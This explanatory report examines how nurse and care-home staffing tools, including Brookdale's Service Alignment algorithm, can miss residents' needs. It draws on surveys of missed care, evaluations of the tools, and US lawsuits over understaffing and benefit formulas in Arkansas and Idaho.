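The wording probably explains part of the difference. "Every two hours" is an exact standard that a busy nurse will know she has missed. Emotional support has no set amount, so she may count a kind word as having provided it. The way the missed rates are calculated also matters. In a Korean survey of 196 nurses, *Association between nurse turnover and missed nursing care in acute care hospitals* (2025), the missed rate was 64% for turning patients and 51% for emotional support, which ranked fifth. Those figures exclude nurses who answered "not applicable", and far more of them did so for turning than for emotional support. Including every nurse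 who answered would lower the rate for turning to 54% and for emotional support to 48%, which would then rank second.

The care most often left undone also varies by country. Conversation topped the RN4CAST list in nine of the 12 countries, but in Greece mouth care and turning ranked above it. *Unfinished nursing care in four central European countries* used a third questionnaire, with 31 items, and nurses most often reported leaving emotional support unfinished. *Strengthening tRansparent reporting of reseArch on uNfinished nursing CARE*, a guideline for researchers in this field, lists emotional support, teaching, coordination and planning as the care most often left unfinished across settings, but warns that inconsistent methods make studies hard to compare.

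The surveys agree more on which tasks nurses keep doing than on which they skip. Blood-sugar checks and vital signs are near the bottom of most MISSCARE rankings of missed care, as treatments are in RN4CAST. Nurses under pressure skip washing and moving patients, even though most staffing tools count those tasks. Allotting time to a task in the tool evidently does not ensure that nurses do it on a short-staffed ward, so a high missed rate is poor evidence that a tool left the task out.

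RN4CAST also points to causes of missed care that have little to do with tools. Nurses missed an average of 3.6 activities. One extra patient per nurse was associated with only about 0.09 more missed activities, while a one-point better score for the working environment, on a four-point scale covering things like leadership and teamwork, was associated with 2.2 fewer. The analysis did not include which staffing tool a hospital used, and a survey at one point in time cannot establish causes.

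### Enough hours without naming the need

A tool can allot enough time for a need that it never mentions, provided that the need rises and falls with something the tool does measure. Suppose that patients on average need half an hour of comfort and conversation for every four hours of physical care. A tool that counts only physical care and adds an eighth to the total will then be right on average. For each patient,

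needed time = 1.125 × counted time + remainder,

where the remainder is positive for somebody unusually anxious and negative for somebody who likes to be left alone. Across a mixed ward the remainders should roughly cancel. They do not cancel on a ward that specialises in anxious patients.

Some evidence suggests that omitted needs do rise with measured ones. The five systems that gave such different hours for the same 256 patients still largely agreed on how to rank them. One would expect this agreement if sicker patients also need more of whatever a system leaves out, but it could also occur if the omitted work were small.

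*Performance of the Safer Nursing Care Tool to measure nurse staffing requirements* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2020) is the best direct test, and the first independent evaluation of that tool. The researchers followed 81 medical and surgical units in four English hospital trusts for a year. Every day they compared the staff on duty with the tool's requirement, and asked the nurse in charge whether there had been enough staff for good care. The results show that the tool does capture some of the real workload. For each hour of registered nursing per patient per day below the requirement, the odds of a "yes" fell by 11% and the odds of the nurse reporting missed care rose by 14%.

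The unmeasured needs did not all average out. For the same difference between actual and required staffing, nurses on surgical units had 46% lower odds of reporting enough staff than nurses on other units, and about twice the odds of reporting missed care. The researchers suggest that surgery brings indirect work, such as arranging transport and escorting patients, that the tool's patient levels do not reflect. More single rooms and higher turnover were also associated with more missed care, but these estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. The same nurse scored the patients and judged the staffing, which could have biased the results.

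Multipliers based on averages can cover one-to-one care over a year but still leave a ward short on a particular day. The researchers used a version of the tool without levels for one-to-one care, but reasoned that the observations behind the multipliers would have included it. They therefore made no extra allowance when calculating how many nurses a unit should employ over the year, but added the hours when calculating the staffing needed on a particular day. Suppose that a ward has, on average, one patient who needs 24-hour one-to-one care every second day. The multipliers would then include 12 hours a day for this care. On a day with three such patients, the ward would need 72 hours and be 60 hours short, or about eight shifts.

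The study also gives reason to be cautious about nurses' reports. Nurses in charge reported missed care on only 5% of shifts. *The association between nurse staffing and omissions in nursing care*, a systematic review, reports that 75% of nurses in England who answered the RN4CAST list of 13 activities said they had left something undone on their last shift. A list can prompt people to tick things they would not otherwise have mentioned, and a nurse in charge who answers one yes-or-no question may not know about every missed conversation, so either figure could be quite inaccurate.

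### Acuity scores computed from records

In some American hospitals, software estimates acuity from patients' electronic records. National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, surveyed its members about this in early 2024 and received more than 2,300 responses. Half said their employer used such a system, and 69% of those, or about a third of all respondents, said its scores did not match their own assessments.

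The union says that the scores miss many educational, psychosocial and emotional needs. If so, either nurses did not chart those needs or the software gave them no weight. The union also describes a vicious circle. Nurses on a short-staffed ward fall behind with their entries. Because the software can use only what they have entered, their patients look less ill than they are, and the ward gets too few staff again.

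The survey is weak evidence of how common the problem is. The union was campaigning for a pause on AI in health care at the time, its press release gives no response rate, and members with a grievance were probably more likely to answer. A mismatch could also mean that the software scored a patient too high. UCLA Health's *Nurses' feedback drives evolution of workload acuity tool* describes checking its system every year against nurses' opinions, with 15,000 survey responses since 2021, but UCLA Health is also an interested party. Independent research could settle the matter, but Meredith and colleagues found little published work on automating such scores.

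### The designers' reply

Reviewers have criticised the evidence for staffing tools for half a century. Griffiths and colleagues cite a 1973 review, with a bibliography of more than 1,000 studies, which concluded that all the methods were weak. Their own search found 37 recent sources, none of them a controlled trial. Most attempts to validate a tool compared its results with nurses' judgement of the workload, so a need that nurses had grown used to leaving unmet could be missing from both. Where patients did better after a hospital adopted a tool, staffing had also increased. Deaths fell at three Australian hospitals that introduced minimum nursing hours for six types of ward, for example, but it is unclear whether the extra nurses would have helped as much without the tool.

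Designers and regulators answer that nobody should use a tool alone. The Shelford Group says managers should combine the tool's results with professional judgement. NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, tells hospitals in its *Endorsed resource* (2023) to use the tool with a guideline that covers staff and ward factors and lists "red flags" for short staffing. Statutory guidance in Wales goes further by naming layout, turnover and administrative work as things to consider, and by giving professional judgement the same weight as the tool's output and data on quality.

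This is a fair answer to many of the omissions, since an experienced ward manager knows about the long corridor and the patient who wanders. The quality data help less. All six organisations that Allen and colleagues studied relied on falls, pressure ulcers and medication errors, mainly because those figures were easy to get. A senior nurse in Wales pointed out that a ward could have few pressure ulcers on a day when three patients waited until three in the afternoon for a wash and lunch went cold before anyone could help with it.

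Judgement may also carry less weight than a tool's number. Griffiths and colleagues warn that people easily give priority to a measured quantity, even a very uncertain one. The recommended 20 days of scoring was enough to estimate the number of posts to within one either way on only 27 of the 86 units they analysed. A manager who persuades others that more staff are needed still needs money and applicants. The organisations in Allen and colleagues' study had to pay for extra posts out of existing budgets, and a finance manager at one of them counted about 250 vacancies.

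## What happened when one chain staffed its homes by algorithm?

Designers of staffing tools rely on managers to correct a tool's staffing number when it is wrong. Brookdale Senior Living has used one such tool, Service Alignment, to help staff hundreds of homes. Former managers say the company discouraged them from exceeding the tool's number, but the company says they were free to do so.

### From stopwatches to a national system

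Service Alignment began at Alterra Healthcare, an operator that Brookdale later absorbed. The Washington Post reports that, about two decades ago, executives looking for ways to raise revenue and cut costs used stopwatches to time carers on jobs from making beds to changing soiled briefs. They put the results into a program. But Brookdale told Senior Housing News that the aim was to identify best practices for meeting residents' needs.

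Frederick Taylor devised the first time study in the late 1800s, after noticing that men at a steel mill were working slowly on purpose. The method suits jobs that take about the same time whenever they are done, but Carri Chan, who studies health-care operations at Columbia Business School, told the Post that caring for patients involves "a lot of variation".

Brookdale used the stopwatch times in the same way as other task-time tools. Brookdale Senior Living's *Q2 2013 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2013) outlines the steps, from assessing each resident to matching staff with a staffing plan.

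The Post dates the rollout to between 2013 and 2016, and it seems to have come in two waves. In February 2014, Brookdale executives told investment analysts that they had been installing the system for about five quarters and had largely finished. Brookdale then merged with another operator, Emeritus, and in mid-2015 it told analysts that it could now begin to apply Service Alignment more widely. The company grew to nearly 1,200 homes in this period.

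The Post reported that Andrew Smith, then chief executive, told analysts that one of the main goals of Service Alignment was "to make sure that we don't over-staff". Those words appear in Brookdale Senior Living's *Q4 2013 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2014), but there Smith called avoiding over-staffing "a secondary goal" and described Service Alignment as "first and foremost a quality tool". He had put the two aims in the same order three months earlier, in Brookdale Senior Living's *Q3 2013 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2013). The newspaper made saving money sound more central than Smith did, although a chief executive would be unlikely to say in public that quality came second.

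In practice the two aims are hard to separate, because hours above the tool's number may be wasted or may go to care that the tool leaves out.

The average saving was small. At the end of 2013, like-for-like labour costs were 1.3% higher than a year earlier, while Brookdale Senior Living put wage growth at about 2.5%. If both figures are right, paid hours fell by about 1.2%, although slightly more rooms were occupied. In a home with 40 hours of care on a shift, that would be a cut of about half an hour. The figures include kitchen and dining staff, and cuts at particular homes could have been much larger than the average.

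### Lifts, buildings and showers

The Post interviewed more than 35 current and former employees, ten of whom had managed homes. Most of the reported failures come from these interviews and from internal documents, some of which became public through lawsuits. Brookdale had 652 homes in 2024, and the employees interviewed were not a random sample of its staff. People with complaints are more likely to talk to a reporter, and lawyers choose documents that help their case. The examples are therefore good evidence of what the calculation could miss, but not of how often it did so.

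Some needs depended on the building. At a home in Chicago, the lifts were so small that staff could not take residents to dinner in large groups, and the extra trips took longer than the tool allotted. If 24 residents need the lift and each round trip takes five minutes, moving them all takes 15 minutes in a lift that holds eight residents and 40 minutes in one that holds three. The residents' assessments would be the same in both buildings, so a tool that used only assessments would give both the same staffing.

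At a home in New Port Richey, Florida, the algorithm recommended fewer carers than there were buildings, much as Greg Brown described in Denver. Suppose a home has three buildings, each with five hours of tasks on the night shift. Two carers with 7.5 productive hours each can do exactly 15 hours of work, but at least one building will always have no carer in it. This would happen even if the time allotted to every task were right, because a sum of task times does not include the need to have somebody there.

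Brookdale recognised a version of this need. On the February 2014 call, an executive said that a home generally needed at least two staff overnight for safety, and that the company tried to find them useful things to do while residents slept. The Post describes carers who also did laundry, cleaned rooms and served meals, a practice Brookdale defended as innovative and efficient. A tool that counts tasks does not count the time a carer spends only listening for residents.

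Patricia McNeal, who managed a Brookdale home in Jacksonville, Florida, said that a resident of its dementia unit wandered outside at about 11:30 one night while her carer was doing laundry. Nobody found the resident until almost seven in the morning. The carer's absence might explain how she got out, but it doesn't explain why nobody noticed she was gone for seven hours. The home's policy, at least by the following year, was to check residents every two hours.

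Slow showers affected other residents too. When a shower for someone with dementia took longer than the allotted 20 minutes, the extra time came out of the whole building's staff hours. Former managers told the Post that some residents then went without showers, rooms stayed dirty and people who needed close supervision did not get it. In 2016 a night-shift worker in Jensen Beach, Florida, told the company's tip line that colleagues were using wet wipes on residents instead of showering them. She said they also kept the thermostat at 64 degrees Fahrenheit (18°C) so that residents would stay in bed.

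It is hard to tell how much of this came from the algorithm. A home can be short-staffed because the tool sets staffing too low or because the manager cannot fill the positions it allows. The tip-line complaint fits either explanation, as does a sales director's 2017 email about a Florida home that was "very short on care staff".

The same uncertainty applies to the most serious case. Louise Walker, an 89-year-old with dementia, died after a fall at the Jacksonville home a few weeks after Brookdale fired McNeal. Police found that staff had left Walker alone for two hours and 40 minutes, and state investigators cited the home for neglect. Two employees were caring for more than a dozen residents in the dementia unit. But a medication technician had gone home early with permission, and the Post does not report how many staff the tool had computed for that night. Brookdale denies any wrongdoing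 in her death.

### More staff, but no more than two

In the email that limited each home to two additional full-time employees, senior director Kelly Rubin wrote that moving a home to a new platform did not justify more staff "because the platforms calculate differently". She has a point, since five tools gave very different hours for the same 256 hospital patients. A jump in the computed hours when a home changes programs may therefore have nothing to do with its residents. The same applies to a drop, but the Post reports that the algorithm forced many homes to cut staff and does not mention any limit on the cuts.

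Capping staff increases but not cuts can cause an overall shortage even when a tool's errors would otherwise cancel out. Suppose two homes have the right number of staff, and a new tool computes five posts too many for one and five too few for the other. If Brookdale followed the tool, the total across both homes would stay the same. With a cap of two on increases and no cap on cuts, the first home gains two posts and the second loses five, so together they have three fewer posts than they need.

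Rubin told the Post that she had expected staffing to rise at the roughly 500 newly acquired homes moving to Service Alignment, because Brookdale tended to staff its homes at a higher level. She said her message was meant to help local managers evaluate the tool's guidance and adjust it to residents' actual needs. If her account is accurate, the cap applied to homes that the company thought had been staffed at a lower level. Nobody has published a count of the positions the cap removed.

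Former employees said that managers who scheduled more staff than the algorithm advised had to propose a plan of correction, and that repeat offenders risked losing part of their annual bonus. Brookdale called this account "inaccurate" but declined to elaborate. If the former employees are right, managers had a strong reason to accept staffing levels they thought were too low. The cost of extra staff would show up immediately, but the harm from understaffing might never appear in any figure that affected a manager's bonus.

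McNeal tried to get the number itself changed. She said residents declined quickly during the pandemic lockdowns, when most spent their days alone in their rooms, and that one man was peeling linoleum off his floor and eating it. Brookdale sent people several times to help her reassess residents, but she said the new assessments never led to more staff hours. This could happen if the assessments did not count the kind of help residents now needed, although an outsider would have to see them to know.

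McNeal then scheduled extra workers as "training" staff without approval. Brookdale fired her for it and wrote that she had failed to "demonstrate good stewardship to the company's resources". The company says her account is inaccurate but would not discuss confidential employment matters.

A tool can also produce too few hours because someone gives it false data. McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, reported on a shareholder's lawsuit alleging that Brookdale intentionally underestimated the data used for its staffing algorithms. Another investor's claims about understaffing ended in a 2025 settlement that included corporate reforms (Ruscoe, 2025, *Brookdale's $1.9M Deal Ends Investor Suit On Understaffing*). The settlement does not establish that either investor's allegations were true.

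### What residents paid for the minutes

When residents needed more time than the tool allotted, Brookdale charged them more. One Texas home's price list included $156 a month for laying out a resident's clothes and toiletries each morning, and $703 a month for periodically redirecting a resident who wandered the hallways.

At the home where the Post calculated about 14 minutes a day of dementia-related help, residents with special cognitive or psychological needs paid an extra $468 to $703 a month for it. That is about seven hours of help over 30 days, so residents paid roughly $67 to $100 per allotted hour. The 14 minutes come from one home's daily plan, and carers may have spent more time than planned. The fee presumably also covered costs other than carers' wages, so it does not show how much profit Brookdale made.

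Linking fees to needs can also discourage staff from recording them. If a resident routinely took long showers, carers were supposed to tell the manager, who would reassess the resident and might raise the fee. Saralyn Kerrigan, who ran a Brookdale home in Connecticut from 2011 to 2014, said that many employees found it hard to keep raising prices for people they worked with every day. A carer who said nothing would save the resident money but keep the extra minutes out of the staffing calculation, even though the assessment had a place to record the need.

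Brookdale told Senior Housing News that Service Alignment does not determine care costs. That could be true if fees were based on a resident's assessment rather than the staffing program, but carers would still have the same reason to keep quiet.

### Brookdale's answers

Brookdale disputes the allegations. Its spokeswoman, Jackie Dickson, told the Post that Service Alignment is a resource that helps local leaders staff their homes appropriately. She said the tool accounts for each home's layout and features, residents' changing needs and regulations, and that Brookdale customises it using feedback from local leaders. The company gave McKnight's Senior Living and Senior Housing News the same assurance about local leaders' discretion.

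The company also said that the newspaper's "handful of examples" left out facts and did not represent its work. It attributed the staffing allegations largely to class actions brought by lawyers seeking fees. Its claim that homes differ has some support. A federal judge refused to let some claims in a California suit proceed as a class action, partly because the plaintiffs had not shown that Brookdale's homes were "similarly staffed". But staffing could differ between homes even if every manager followed the tool exactly, because the residents differ.

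Brookdale pointed to high customer satisfaction rankings from *US News & World Report* and J.D. Power. The industry's trade association, Argentum, cited surveys in which 99% of senior living residents said they felt safe. These results make it less likely that most residents were as badly off as those in the news reports. They are much weaker evidence about people with advanced dementia, who often cannot answer a survey and need some of the care that managers said the tool missed.

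Neither the Post nor Brookdale has published a comparison that could show how the algorithm affected residents. Researchers would need records of falls, hospital visits and missed care from homes with similar residents, some using Service Alignment and others not. The rollout offered a reasonable opportunity for this, because many homes adopted the system about two years before others. Without a comparison, the algorithm's effects are difficult to separate from those of tight budgets and unfilled jobs. The Post found understaffing throughout the industry, and Brookdale lost money in 18 of the 19 years before the article.

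The Chicago home provides some support for both sides. A former manager said that after managers there complained, Brookdale sent someone to study how long it took to move residents, then agreed to restore the staffing level from before Service Alignment. So the company adjusted staffing for a building's layout at least once, but only after people who worked there noticed the problem and asked for an exception. The need was also easy to demonstrate, because anyone could time the trips at the lifts. Greg Brown's complaint in Denver was about buildings left with no carer, which a study of task times would not reveal, and he resigned after three months.

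## What have the lawsuits shown?

Lawyers for residents have sued many American operators over short staffing. To show that a home had too few staff, they need a benchmark for adequate staffing. The suits against assisted living chains in California mostly used the companies' own assessments of their residents. Other suits relied on minimum hours set by law, the duties of company directors or the rules that bind public agencies.

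Most of these cases settled before trial, so the record consists mainly of allegations, experts' calculations and judges' decisions about procedure. The most important decision was usually class certification, in which a judge decides whether a few people can sue on behalf of thousands. The judge considers whether the same evidence could answer the main questions for everyone. Either way, the ruling does not decide whether the company did anything wrong.

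### Sunrise and the promise to assess

Sunrise Senior Living assesses its residents when they move in and at least every six months after that. Sunrise assigns points to each assessed need, and the points determine the resident's service level, which determines part of their fees. Residents and their relatives sued, alleging that anyone who read Sunrise's contract would expect it to employ enough staff to deliver the care it had assessed residents as needing, and that its staffing formula did not ensure this (*Heredia v. Sunrise Senior Living, LLC*, U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2021).

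The plaintiffs asked for refunds of their move-in fees and part of their care fees, and did not claim for injuries. This made it easier to sue as a class, because every resident had signed a similar contract and was subject to the same formula. A claim for missed showers would have needed evidence about each resident's showers. *Class Action Staffing Claims Against Senior Living Communities* (2023), a bulletin from the law firm Hanson Bridgett, notes that some plaintiffs have adopted such theories to strengthen their class claims.

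The court blacked out most details of the formula in the public version of its ruling, but left in the plaintiffs' evidence that the formula rounded target staffing down. If a company always rounds down, gains at some homes can't offset the hours lost at others. The plaintiffs also alleged that the company knew the formula put carers in an "impossible" position.

Sunrise answered that its contracts did not mention staffing levels, that local managers could vary those levels, and that managers and coordinators also helped with care. It argued that its target hours were far above what residents needed. It also cited declarations from relatives of 226 residents that staffing was adequate.

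Judge Josephine Staton certified the class in November 2021. It covered 43 homes in California and at least 2,400 current and former residents, or 3,059 by Sunrise's estimate. Staton relied on the similar contracts, the shared staffing model and evidence that local staff had little freedom to change carers' hours. Evidence from the 226 satisfied families did not defeat the claim, which was about what Sunrise had told everyone who signed a contract. Their evidence would matter more in judging the quality of care, although Sunrise presumably chose which families to present.

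Sunrise appealed. The business lobby supported it, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* summarise its objection that the residents alleged "a mere risk of a risk of injury". In August 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the certification in *Heredia v. Sunrise Senior Living, LLC*. The decision is an unpublished memorandum, so it does not bind judges in other cases. McKnight's Senior Living reported that the suit was thought to be the first of its kind to win certification. Sunrise later settled for $18.2 million, and no jury decided whether its homes had been short of staff.

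Emeritus, Atria, Oakmont and Aegis, four other assisted living operators, also settled suits over staffing. For three years, Aegis had to staff its homes based on the tasks listed in residents' assessments. That would help a resident whose assessment listed a shower that nobody had time to give, but not one whose need was missing from the assessment.

### Counting Brookdale's missing hours

Residents of Brookdale's California homes sued the company in July 2017, alleging that it systematically understaffed its 89 homes in the state. The case is usually called *Stiner v. Brookdale*. Two experts tried to show understaffing at six of the homes, and the judge reviewed their work when he ruled on class certification (Gilliam 2023, in *Eidler et al v. Brookdale Senior Living, Inc. et al*).

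Cristina Flores, a nurse with a doctorate in health policy, used what she called a "simple math analysis". For each day she calculated

shortfall = hours needed for every listed service − hours of carers' time available.

The listed services were the ones in Brookdale's own records of what each resident required. Flores concluded that all six homes were "chronically understaffed".

Brookdale objected that she had misread its data and that her view of the total task times contradicted her conclusions in other cases. It also pointed out that carers combine tasks and help several residents at once. Suppose a carer helps three residents eat lunch over the same half hour. Adding up the task times gives 90 minutes, but the carer spends only 30. Counting shared time more than once makes a home look shorter of staff than it is.

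A daily total also hides shortages at busy times, such as early morning. Dale Schroyer, a systems engineer, therefore used discrete-event simulation, a computer model that plays out tasks and staff minute by minute. In a typical model, each task has a time, a place and a duration. When a task comes due, the program assigns a free carer, who walks to the resident and can do nothing else until the task is finished. If every carer is busy, the resident waits. At the end of the day, the program counts the tasks that were late or never done.

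For example, one carer is working on a corridor between eight and nine in the morning, and three residents ring at eight, each needing 20 minutes of help. The carer has exactly enough time for all three, but in the simulation the second resident waits 20 minutes and the third waits 40. If the third cannot safely wait more than half an hour for the toilet, the program records a failure.

Schroyer's inputs included floor plans as well as Brookdale's data and policies. He ran more than 1.3 million tests, an average of over 210,000 per home, on days from a three-year period for which Brookdale had supplied fairly complete data. Three years have about 1,095 days, so he must have run each day at least 190 times on average for each home. Repeating a day shows how much the result depends on chance, such as whether two residents ring at once, but it cannot correct errors in the inputs. If a model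 allots 30 minutes to a task that takes 20, every run will contain that error.

The experts calculated an average shortfall of 41.5% per home per day. If that is a share of the required hours, a home that needed 100 hours of care had 58.5. Carers could have done everything if they completed about 1.7 hours of listed tasks in each hour they worked. They can help several residents at once during lunch, but they can't do that when helping someone shower, so overlapping tasks alone probably don't explain the whole gap. Other errors could explain more of it. Brookdale complained that the experts had counted the hours of only some staff and had ignored the effects of the pandemic.

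Brookdale accepted that simulation can be a useful guide to staffing in some industries, but objected that Schroyer had used unverified assumptions and invalid data, and had skipped at least two critical kinds of validation. One of Brookdale's experts, Sheldon Jacobson, had written his doctoral thesis on analysing the output of simulation models. The most convincing check would be to simulate a day on which someone had observed the home, and see whether care went undone where the program predicted.

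Gilliam allowed both experts' evidence, which meant only that it was reliable enough to consider at this stage. Both experts used the same six Brookdale homes, which are about 7% of Brookdale's homes in the state and may not be typical of the rest. Flores and Schroyer had also given evidence against Sunrise. In that case, Flores based her task times on Sunrise's estimates, her 25 years of experience and a small study at her own homes, which had six residents each. Staton admitted that evidence too, but wrote that she did not rely heavily on Schroyer's calculations.

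### Why the judge refused the staffing classes

The plaintiffs proposed two classes based on understaffing. The first covered more than 3,600 residents with disabilities who needed help with daily activities. Federal disability law requires companies to make "reasonable modifications" for disabled customers, and the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Brookdale had broken it by refusing a request to change its staffing policies. They said a court could decide for the whole class at once whether adding staff would be reasonable.

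Gilliam disagreed. Whether a modification is reasonable depends on the person's disability, how well the change would work and what it would cost. A court would have to examine how each home was staffed, what its staff did or failed to do, and how that affected each resident. Judges in North Carolina, Colorado and New York had refused to certify classes in earlier understaffing cases for similar reasons.

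Brookdale also used Flores's figures in its defense. It pointed out that they showed "wide discrepancies" between homes, and argued that a common staffing model therefore could not have determined staffing. Gilliam accepted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the homes were similarly staffed, particularly given Brookdale's evidence that local directors had discretion.

The same formula can still produce different shortfalls at different homes. If a tool allots 20 minutes for a shower that takes 40 for residents with dementia, a home where five such residents shower each day will be 100 minutes short, and one where 20 do will be 400 minutes short. A plaintiff could support this explanation by showing that the gap grows with the number of residents who have dementia. The plaintiff would also need evidence that managers had to follow the tool, a point on which former managers and the company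 disagree.

The second class resembled the one in *Heredia*. The plaintiffs said its roughly 7,100 members had paid too much because Brookdale's contracts misled them about staffing. Gilliam found no evidence that every member had overpaid. Brookdale sold each resident a different package, with extra services costing up to $2,595 a month, the price for changing wound dressings. Under the plaintiffs' theory, a resident who bought one hour of care a week and one who bought 80 had both been overcharged, whatever care they received.

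Patrick Kennedy, the plaintiffs' economist, proposed to calculate the overcharge from the staffing shortfall. He reasoned that if a home had only 80% of the staff it needed, residents who knew this would have paid 80% of the price for care. Staton had accepted this method in the Sunrise case. Gilliam objected that Kennedy had assumed the overcharge without evidence, such as a survey of what people would pay. The method also used staffing on particular days after residents moved in, although the alleged harm took place when they signed.

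The two judges reached opposite results on similar claims, with evidence from the same three experts. They disagreed partly about the law and partly about how much control each company had over its homes. Gilliam ruled four months before the appeal court upheld Staton, and he acknowledged that the appeal court's decision might require him to reconsider. The case against Brookdale nevertheless ended without a certified class for understaffing.

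### Two years of reports

The parties settled in 2025, and Judge Gilliam gave final approval that October. *Stiner v. Brookdale Senior Living, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) sets out the terms for the four classes he had certified, all concerning wheelchair access or transport. Brookdale agreed to renovate three homes and to keep letting residents stay in their wheelchairs on its buses.

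The staffing terms cover only Brookdale's San Ramon and Scotts Valley homes, where the two plaintiffs who were still Brookdale residents lived. The terms are part of the settlement of those plaintiffs' individual claims, and that settlement did not need Gilliam's approval. Rosen Bien Galvan & Grunfeld, one of the law firms for the residents, called the terms "significant victories" that make staffing more transparent.

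An injunction requires the director of each home or a deputy to tell the plaintiffs' lawyers, twice a year for two years, whether care hours fell below the Service Alignment benchmarks, and if so, why. The reports are confidential, and nobody can use them in other lawsuits. The injunction is attached to a statement by one of the firm's partners (Grunfeld, 2025, *Declaration of Gay Crosthwait Grunfeld in Support of Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion*).

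These reports could show that a need was overridden, but not that the tool had left one out. A home that met its benchmark every month would report no shortage even if the benchmark was far too low.

They could also miss some of the days on which a home was short. Each report covers only the three months before it, so about half the months go unreported. For the months that are covered, Brookdale compares monthly totals with the benchmark. A home with a benchmark of 40 hours a day could have 45 hours on half the days and 35 on the other half. Its monthly total would match the benchmark, even though residents went without five hours of care on about 15 days.

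Other terms concern what Brookdale tells customers. Staff at the two homes may no longer say that assessments alone determine staffing, or that the home adjusts its staffing whenever someone moves in or a resident's needs change. Brookdale will also keep a clause in its California contracts warning that a change in a resident's care plan "may not result in a change in the level of staff". These terms make what customers are told more accurate, but they don't add staff. They would also make it harder for a future resident to claim, as the plaintiffs in *Heredia* did, that the contract implied enough staff to meet everyone's assessed needs.

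Under the injunction, the two homes will "continue to" consider residents' assessed tasks, the building's layout and carers' ability to do tasks in parallel when they set staffing. Layout was one of the needs that former managers said the tool missed. But "continue to" implies that Brookdale already did this, and the injunction leaves the result to local managers' reasonable discretion.

The case took almost eight years to get this far. The two sides questioned about 62 witnesses before trial and exchanged more than 3.3 million pages. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked for $14.5 million, which Grunfeld said was about a third of their fees and costs. They had struggled to find current residents willing to testify, and residents who depend on a home's staff for washing and meals have good reason to be wary of suing it.

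### Minimum hours set by law

Courts can apply a legal minimum much more easily than an assessment. In 2010 a California jury found that Skilled Healthcare Group's nursing homes had failed to provide the state's minimum of 3.2 nursing hours per resident per day. The jury awarded about $670 million, and the company then settled for about $63 million. The Sweetwater settlement of July 2026 also concerned legal minimum hours.

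Under a minimum of 3.2 hours per resident per day, a home with 100 residents must provide 320 hours daily. If its payroll shows 290, it is 30 hours short, and a lawyer can establish this without looking at anyone's care plan. The shortfall is the same for everyone who lived there that day. This spares plaintiffs much of the individual evidence that Gilliam thought an understaffing claim would need, although they may still have to show how the shortfall harmed them.

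Plaintiffs in another case, before the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, wanted the operators to give up the part of residents' Medicare and Medicaid payments that corresponded to staffing hours the residents were entitled to but did not receive. Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, pays for much of the country's nursing home care. The plaintiffs' approach also puts a price on missing hours without identifying which tasks each resident missed.

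Unlike an assessment, a flat minimum counts the same hours for every resident whatever their needs, so some of that time may go to company or supervision that no form records. But a home full of people with advanced dementia could provide 320 hours and still be badly understaffed. Most states set no minimum for assisted living, so the benchmark is often unavailable there.

### What Brookdale's directors owed its investors

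Shareholders sued over understaffing for a different reason. Some brought derivative suits, in which investors sue a company's directors on the company's behalf. The investors allege that the directors' management harmed the company, for example by losing it money or damaging its reputation. Courts judge the directors by their duty to the company and its investors, so residents' care matters only as far as it bears on that duty.

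Investors normally have to ask the board to act before they sue, unless they can show that asking would be futile. In January 2024 a federal judge ruled that a suit by Brookdale investors could not go ahead because they had done neither, according to a news report reposted by NASGA (2025), a group that campaigns against abuse by legal guardians. The investors appealed, but both sides expected to drop the appeal if the court approved a settlement in a related case.

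That related suit settled in July 2025 for $1.9 million and some corporate reforms. The sum is less than $3,000 for each of the 652 homes Brookdale had in 2024, so it is unlikely to change what a home spends on carers, though the reforms might have more effect. The 2024 ruling concerned procedure and did not decide whether the homes were understaffed.

### Challenges to the formula itself

The suits against private chains were mostly about whether a company had supplied the staff that its assessments implied. In Arkansas and Idaho, people who received care through Medicaid challenged the formulas that turned their assessments into hours or money.

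Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled people at home. Until 2016, nurses assessed each person and used their own judgement to decide how many hours the state would fund. The state then switched to a version of the Resource Utilization Groups, the classification that Medicare had used to pay nursing homes. A computer placed each person in a group, and the group determined the hours. Care for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, fell from 56 hours a week to 32.

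Bradley Ledgerwood and other recipients sued. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from using the system on them. A trial judge struck the rule down the following year because the department had not properly told the public about the change. The ruling did not decide how many hours anyone needed, and a state can correct the lack of notice by announcing the same formula properly.

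The litigation uncovered faults in the calculation. The software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave many people too few hours. Their assessments recorded the condition, but the program gave it too little weight or none, and lawyers could find the error by comparing the program with the rules it was supposed to follow. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, also described an assessor who had recorded no foot problems for a person whose foot had been amputated. The answer was literally true, but a person who has lost a foot may need more help than a person with a sore foot.

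Idaho used a formula to set annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When many budgets fell, the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a class action on behalf of about 4,000 people, the plaintiffs obtained the formula and had experts examine it. The state had discarded about two-thirds of the records it meant to build the formula from, because of errors and missing or implausible data. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that using it violated the recipients' constitutional right to due process, or fair treatment by the state. The state then agreed to develop a new formula.

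Unlike the judges in the cases against Sunrise and Brookdale, the Idaho judge ruled on the formula's reliability. But due process restricts only governments, so a resident who pays a private company for care cannot use it to challenge the company's staffing tool. She has to rely on her contract, consumer or disability law, or any staffing rules her state has.

### Care that nobody promised

Most of the private suits concern needs that an operator had assessed and then allegedly failed to staff. This follows from how the plaintiffs measured the shortfall. The woman with dementia described at the start needs 95 minutes of care a day, including 30 minutes of company, but her assessment lists only 65 minutes. If the home provides 50, an expert who starts from the assessment will find a shortfall of

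65 − 50 = 15 minutes,

although she is really 45 minutes short. If the home provides the full 65, the expert will find no shortfall at all, and she will still sit alone in the late afternoon.

The simulation has the same limitation. Schroyer could vary when tasks arose and how long carers took to reach a resident, but the program could only send carers to tasks on its list. If nobody had listed the half hour of company, the simulation could not show that the resident missed it, however many times it ran.

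Plaintiffs can mention needs that their experts do not count. Rosen Bien Galvan & Grunfeld's *Fourth Amended Complaint* (2023) includes games, films, scenic drives and other social activities alongside toileting and medication. A home can schedule these social activities, but they may not help somebody who becomes frightened at five o'clock.

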